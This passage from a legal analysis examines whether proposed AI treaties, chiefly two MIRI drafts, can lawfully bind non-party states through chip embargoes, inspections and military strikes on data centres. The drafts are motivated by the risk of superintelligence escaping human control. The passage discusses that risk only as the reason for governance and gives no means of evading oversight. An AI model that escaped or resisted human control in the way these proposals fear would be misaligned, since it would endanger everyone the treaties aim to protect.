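Pavel proposes reform through a new version of the Vienna Convention, which the International Law Commission would draft and states would negotiate. She expects its limits on consent to become customary law once enough states have joined, and then to bind the rest. That step is doubtful under present law, and a persistent objector could still claim an exemption.

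Dividing the decision would be safer. A scientific panel could assess the danger, states could settle the rule and its costs by a double majority, and a court could rule on alleged breaches. No single body would control the whole decision, and a refusing state could argue its case in several places. But creating these bodies would require agreement from states whose refusals the bodies would judge.

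## What do proposed AI agreements say about states that stay out?

As of December 2026, no treaty limits how powerful an AI system a state may build, and no governments appear to be negotiating one. Researchers have drafted such treaties, and some drafts explicitly address non-parties. The most detailed ones would deny non-parties AI chips, which the parties could mostly do without anyone else's consent. They would also let parties attack a non-party's data centres, which the UN Charter almost certainly forbids.

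### Where AI diplomacy stands

Article 25 of the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence encourages parties to help non-parties act consistently with the convention and join it. The Council, a human rights organisation of 46 states, opened the convention for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain, Israel, Canada, Japan and the European Union have signed it, but China did not take part in the negotiations. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council members. Its parties promise that their use of AI will respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but they need not apply it to activities that protect national security. The convention does not limit the size or power of models.

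The United States and China have agreed only to a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, which they announced in September 2026. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes each country's announcement. The two are nearly identical, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, the American side also wants to share good practice in testing advanced models.

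Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that, according to the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. An oral promise can bind a state. In 1933 the Permanent Court of International Justice held that Norway's foreign minister had bound his country by telling a Danish diplomat that it would not obstruct Denmark's claim to Greenland. But Bessent's account is very general and does not cover the training of models. A promise between two states also would not bind a third. At the Asia-Pacific summit the same day, Trump said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

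Trump signed the White House accord of 29 September with the heads of six technology companies, not with other states. The companies promised internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable.

Among uses of AI, governments have come closest to negotiating a binding rule on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. Experts from the states in a 1980 convention on conventional weapons had until the end of 2026 to agree on elements of an "instrument", which might not be binding. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, found that deep disagreements remained, including over whether new rules were needed. The group works by consensus, so any one state can block an agreement.

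### The two MIRI drafts

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, has long warned about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In September 2025 its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and president Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that building superintelligence with present methods would cause human extinction. The book's website includes *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, whose drafters admit that they are "not well-versed in international law". In November MIRI researchers published a later version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

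Both drafts limit training by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or arithmetic steps, it uses. They ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, and any further training of an existing model that takes more than 10²³ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP must be declared in advance, and international staff may monitor them or refuse permission. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must stay in a monitored facility.

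These limits are low. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. They set the limits cautiously because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and because better methods get more out of the same computation every year.

The drafts differ most over who governs. The If Anyone Builds It draft creates an agency in which every party has a vote. Its council has 15 seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten that the parties fill by election. An amendment fails if any party rejects it. In the November version, the council starts with only the United States and China. Each has a veto, and together they can amend the agreement without the other parties' approval, so a state that joined could be bound by terms it never accepted.

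### What the drafts provide for outsiders

Under Article I of both drafts, only parties may own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. The If Anyone Builds It draft applies a "presumption of denial" to sales of AI chips and chip-making equipment to non-parties. Parties would also need the agency's permission to sell non-parties other chips made with 28-nanometre or finer technology, which manufacturers have used since about 2011 for many ordinary products.

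Article I also requires each party to "assist, or not impede" reasonable measures by other parties to prevent the development of superintelligence in non-party states. By contrast, the NPT's first article only forbids nuclear-armed parties from helping others get nuclear weapons. A party that opposed a planned strike on a non-party state could comply with the AI agreement by standing aside, but selling that state air defences would arguably be a breach.

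Article XII lets a single party take "Protective Actions" against any state, party or not, if there is credible evidence that it is developing superintelligence or is about to. These actions include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Except in emergencies, sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council must come first. The attacking state must publish its reasons, limit harm to civilians, and stop once the danger has passed. It may not use the threat as a pretext for conquest or regime change. The other parties promise not to retaliate or to treat the action as aggression.

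The evidence requirement is weaker than it looks, because the drafts presume that any unauthorised development above the training limits aims at superintelligence. An outsider that trained a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 could therefore meet the test for being attacked without intending to build anything like superintelligence.

A state that wanted to leave the treaty would have to give 12 months' notice and, in that time, destroy or hand over its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. After leaving, it would still face the threat of force under Article XII. The duty to give up the hardware has a firm legal basis, since the state accepted it on joining and treaties can set the terms of withdrawal. The continuing threat of force lacks a firm legal basis, for the same reasons that apply to other states outside the treaty.

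The MIRI Technical Governance Team also proposes incentives to join. Members could use the coalition's computing clusters for approved purposes, and richer members would help poorer ones with costs. Outsiders would face sanctions and bans on imports of their AI services. The team expects outsiders' existing chips to wear out and become obsolete. It suggests a voluntary arrangement for Taiwan, whose disputed status would complicate membership. Taiwan already accepts nuclear inspections under an agreement with the United States and the IAEA, although it is not a party to the NPT.

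### Proposals with other answers

Stauffacher (2026), who heads the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva, proposes a much narrower treaty in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*. Its binding rules would cover only loss of control and the misuse of advanced AI for biological, cyber or military harm, and only for systems that took roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP to train and had shown abilities well beyond earlier ones. States would keep control of everything else, much as governments after the 2008 financial crisis agreed on common standards only for banks whose failure could endanger the financial system.

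Stauffacher would win over reluctant states by offering them access to technology, and his paper has no provision for attacking them. Rich countries would fund shared computing centres and open models that any country could adapt. He notes that 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, belong to none of the main international AI initiatives. The weakness of his plan is that it has little to offer a holdout that can already build frontier systems, and little to threaten it with.

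In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that rivals would sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance, by cyberattack or if necessary by striking data centres, and that this threat could deter such a bid. Their scheme needs no treaty, so it does not distinguish between parties and non-parties. It describes how states might behave but does not give them a legal right to do so.

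### Which measures need consent?

| Measure against an outsider | Does it need consent? | Main legal obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to sell it chips or chip-making machines | No | Trade treaties, unless a security exception applies |
| Ban imports of its AI services | No | The same |
| Prosecute one's own citizens for working on its projects | No | Police cannot arrest them on its territory |
| Declare it bound by the training limits | Yes | A treaty creates no duties for non-parties |
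| Inspect its data centres | Yes | Its sovereignty over its territory |
| Seize chips on their way to it by sea | Yes, from the ship's flag state | Freedom of the high seas |
| Sabotage or bomb its data centres | Yes | The UN Charter's ban on force |

In each of these cases, the Security Council could bind states without their consent, if no permanent member vetoed the decision. Customary international law could also bind a state that stays out to a limit on AI, but not to a particular treaty's inspections.

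Refusing to trade is usually retorsion, which a state may use even if the other side has broken no obligation. The United States already refuses some trade without an AI treaty. Bessent said in November that it would restrict sales of advanced chips to China, according to Rediff. World Trade Organization rules let members restrict trade to protect essential security interests in war or another emergency in international relations. In 2019, a panel in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia ruled that judges may check whether such an emergency exists. A chip embargo against a friendly country that had merely declined to sign a treaty would be hard to defend on that basis.

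Governments can also put conditions on access to their markets. The European Union's AI Act applies to foreign companies that sell AI models in the EU, whether or not their home governments approve. A coalition with large markets could enforce a training limit the same way, but a foreign company that sold only at home could ignore it.

Seizing goods is much harder to justify. In December 2002 Spanish forces, acting on an American request, boarded a ship in the Arabian Sea carrying North Korean missiles to Yemen. American officials decided they could stop and search the ship but had no clear authority to seize the missiles, because no rule prohibited Yemen from buying them, so they let the ship go. A cargo of chips bound for a non-party would raise the same problem.

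A party might agree in advance to the use of force on its own territory. The African Union's founding treaty gives the Union a right to intervene in a member state in cases of genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity. Lawyers disagree about whether such advance consent would make the use of force lawful without the Security Council's approval. A state outside the treaty has given no such consent. If the parties promised not to call an attack on it aggression, the target and any other state outside the treaty could still call it that. A treaty clause that authorised aggression would be void, because the ban on aggression is a peremptory norm.

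### Does self-defence cover an attack on a data centre?

Article XII relies on Article 51 of the UN Charter and adds that self-defence "may require pre-emptive actions". But Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". The ICJ held in *Nicaragua* that only the gravest uses of force count as armed attacks. Training a model on one's own territory is not a use of force.

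States disagree about whether they may strike before an attack begins. Supporters of a limited right to do so cite the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces burned in December 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, replied that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means". Many governments accept a right to act against an imminent attack on roughly those terms. Others rely on the text of Article 51, and the ICJ has never settled the question.

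The best argument for the MIRI drafts relies on a broader idea of imminence. In 2017 Britain's attorney general, Jeremy Wright, said that states should also consider how likely and how serious an attack is, and whether they will have another chance to stop it. If a system had escaped human control, there might be no later chance. But Wright was describing planned attacks, and a government that allows a reckless training run is not planning to attack anyone. In 2003 the ICJ rejected an American claim of self-defence against Iran in the Persian Gulf, partly because the evidence did not show that Iran had aimed at American ships. A state that invoked Article 51 to attack such a training run would have to treat a possible accident as an armed attack.

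The argument for an attack is stronger if a state is building an AI system as a weapon, but the attacker would still have to show that the weapon's use was imminent. The attacker couldn't plead necessity instead, because no excuse is available for breaching a peremptory norm.

Scher and colleagues list precedents for Protective Actions, but most of them have a different legal basis. The sanctions on Iran and North Korea were Security Council decisions. When the United States and Britain bombed Iraq in 1998, they claimed authority from earlier Council resolutions. No government has acknowledged Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges around 2010, or defended it as lawful, so it is poor evidence of what the law permits.

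Israel and the United States struck Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Israel said it had to stop Iran from getting a bomb, and the United States told the Security Council that it was acting in collective self-defence. The BRICS countries, which include India, China and Brazil, condemned the strikes as a violation of international law. President Macron of France shared the aim of preventing an Iranian bomb but said the American strikes had no legal basis. NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, denied that they were unlawful, and several other Western leaders supported them without making a legal case.

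In February 2026 the United States and Israel began a much larger campaign against Iran. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, condemned both the attack and Iran's retaliation. Norway's foreign minister objected that a preventive strike is lawful only against an immediate threat. States were less united in their reactions than in 1981, when the Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's attack on an Iraqi reactor. Even so, their reactions don't show that states in general accept preventive self-defence.

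A strike over AI would also be harder to defend than the strikes on Iran. Iran and Israel had fired missiles at each other in 2024, and Iran had promised under the NPT not to build nuclear weapons. A state that stays out of an AI agreement might not have threatened anyone or made any comparable promise.

### A small state that hosts a data centre

Suppose a small country with cheap electricity stays out of a treaty like MIRI's, and a foreign company uses a data centre there to train a model with 10²⁵ FLOP. The conditions for binding a state that refuses were grave harm to others, a fair chance for that state to take part, fair burdens, review, and using the least intrusive means.

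Exceeding the limit does not by itself show a danger of grave harm. Companies have trained many models at that scale without a catastrophe, and the limit is deliberately set far below any level that anyone can show to be dangerous. Evidence that the company was close to building a system it could not control would be much more persuasive.

Under the If Anyone Builds It draft, the state would have had a reasonable chance to take part, since it could have voted in the conference and stood for a council seat. Under the November version, it would have had no vote on the rules. Its burden would depend on whether the coalition had offered it enough to replace the income from the data centre.

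Both drafts have weak procedures for reviewing Protective Actions. Article XI lets a party complain that another has misused them, but gives non-parties no such right. Under the November version, the United States and China would judge whether an attack was justified, although they would be the states most likely to have carried it out.

Less intrusive measures than bombing the site would probably work. The company's home government could order it to stop, and its suppliers could withhold replacement chips. Bombing could hurt people with no part in the dispute. Stauffacher describes how strikes on commercial data centres in the Gulf during the 2026 hostilities disrupted banking, payments and transport in neighbouring states that were not fighting.

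The conditions would support a duty on this state to stop a demonstrably dangerous project and admit inspectors it could trust, but not a duty to obey whatever limit Washington and Beijing chose.

### A leading developer that refuses

If China and most other states joined but the United States stayed out, the case for binding it would be stronger in several respects. Its companies do much of the most dangerous work, it is rich enough to bear the cost, and the drafts offer it more influence than almost any other state. Its best reply would be that it honestly disagrees about the danger. It could also say that the burden is large, since Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement gives up the American lead in AI.

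If the United States stayed out, the other states would have few ways to make it comply. American companies design most AI chips, though a coalition that included Taiwan and the Netherlands would have real influence, since chip production depends on both. Military action against a nuclear-armed state could start the kind of catastrophe that the treaty is supposed to prevent. If China stayed out instead, it would be more vulnerable to a chip embargo but just as dangerous to attack.

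Scher and colleagues accept that no agreement would work without both the United States and China. They estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused alone, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. That estimate weakens the case for using force early against states that stay out, because the two countries would have time to offer them better terms.

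### Would a ban freeze the leaders' advantage?

The drafts would stop new large training runs but let people keep using existing models. American and Chinese companies would keep systems trained with far more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and nobody else could lawfully train an equivalent. For a country that started late, the limit would work much like the NPT's cut-off date.

Xi has warned that unequal access to AI could create "new historical injustices", according to The Daily Jagran. Stauffacher thinks most countries would reject a binding treaty if the states that already had the technology seemed to be "pulling up the ladder". He adds that much of the Global South believes the NPT's promise to share peaceful technology was never properly kept, so promises of later help with AI would not convince it.

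MIRI can reply that the leading countries would give up the most, since they are about to build more powerful systems. The limits would also apply to everyone equally from the day the treaty took effect, unlike the NPT's ban on acquiring nuclear weapons. This is a good reply for future systems, but it doesn't address the models the leading countries would keep. If superintelligence really would kill everyone, no country loses by being unable to build it, but a country does lose if its hospitals, companies and armed forces must depend on models that two foreign governments control.

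Parties could reduce this unfairness without raising the training limit. They could guarantee every member access to the best existing models on equal terms, or give the international body control of those models. Either change would require the United States and China to give up some of their present advantage when the treaty began. Stauffacher's higher threshold would also reduce the unfairness, because it would leave most countries free to train the models they want, but it would permit training runs at least a hundred times larger than MIRI considers safe.
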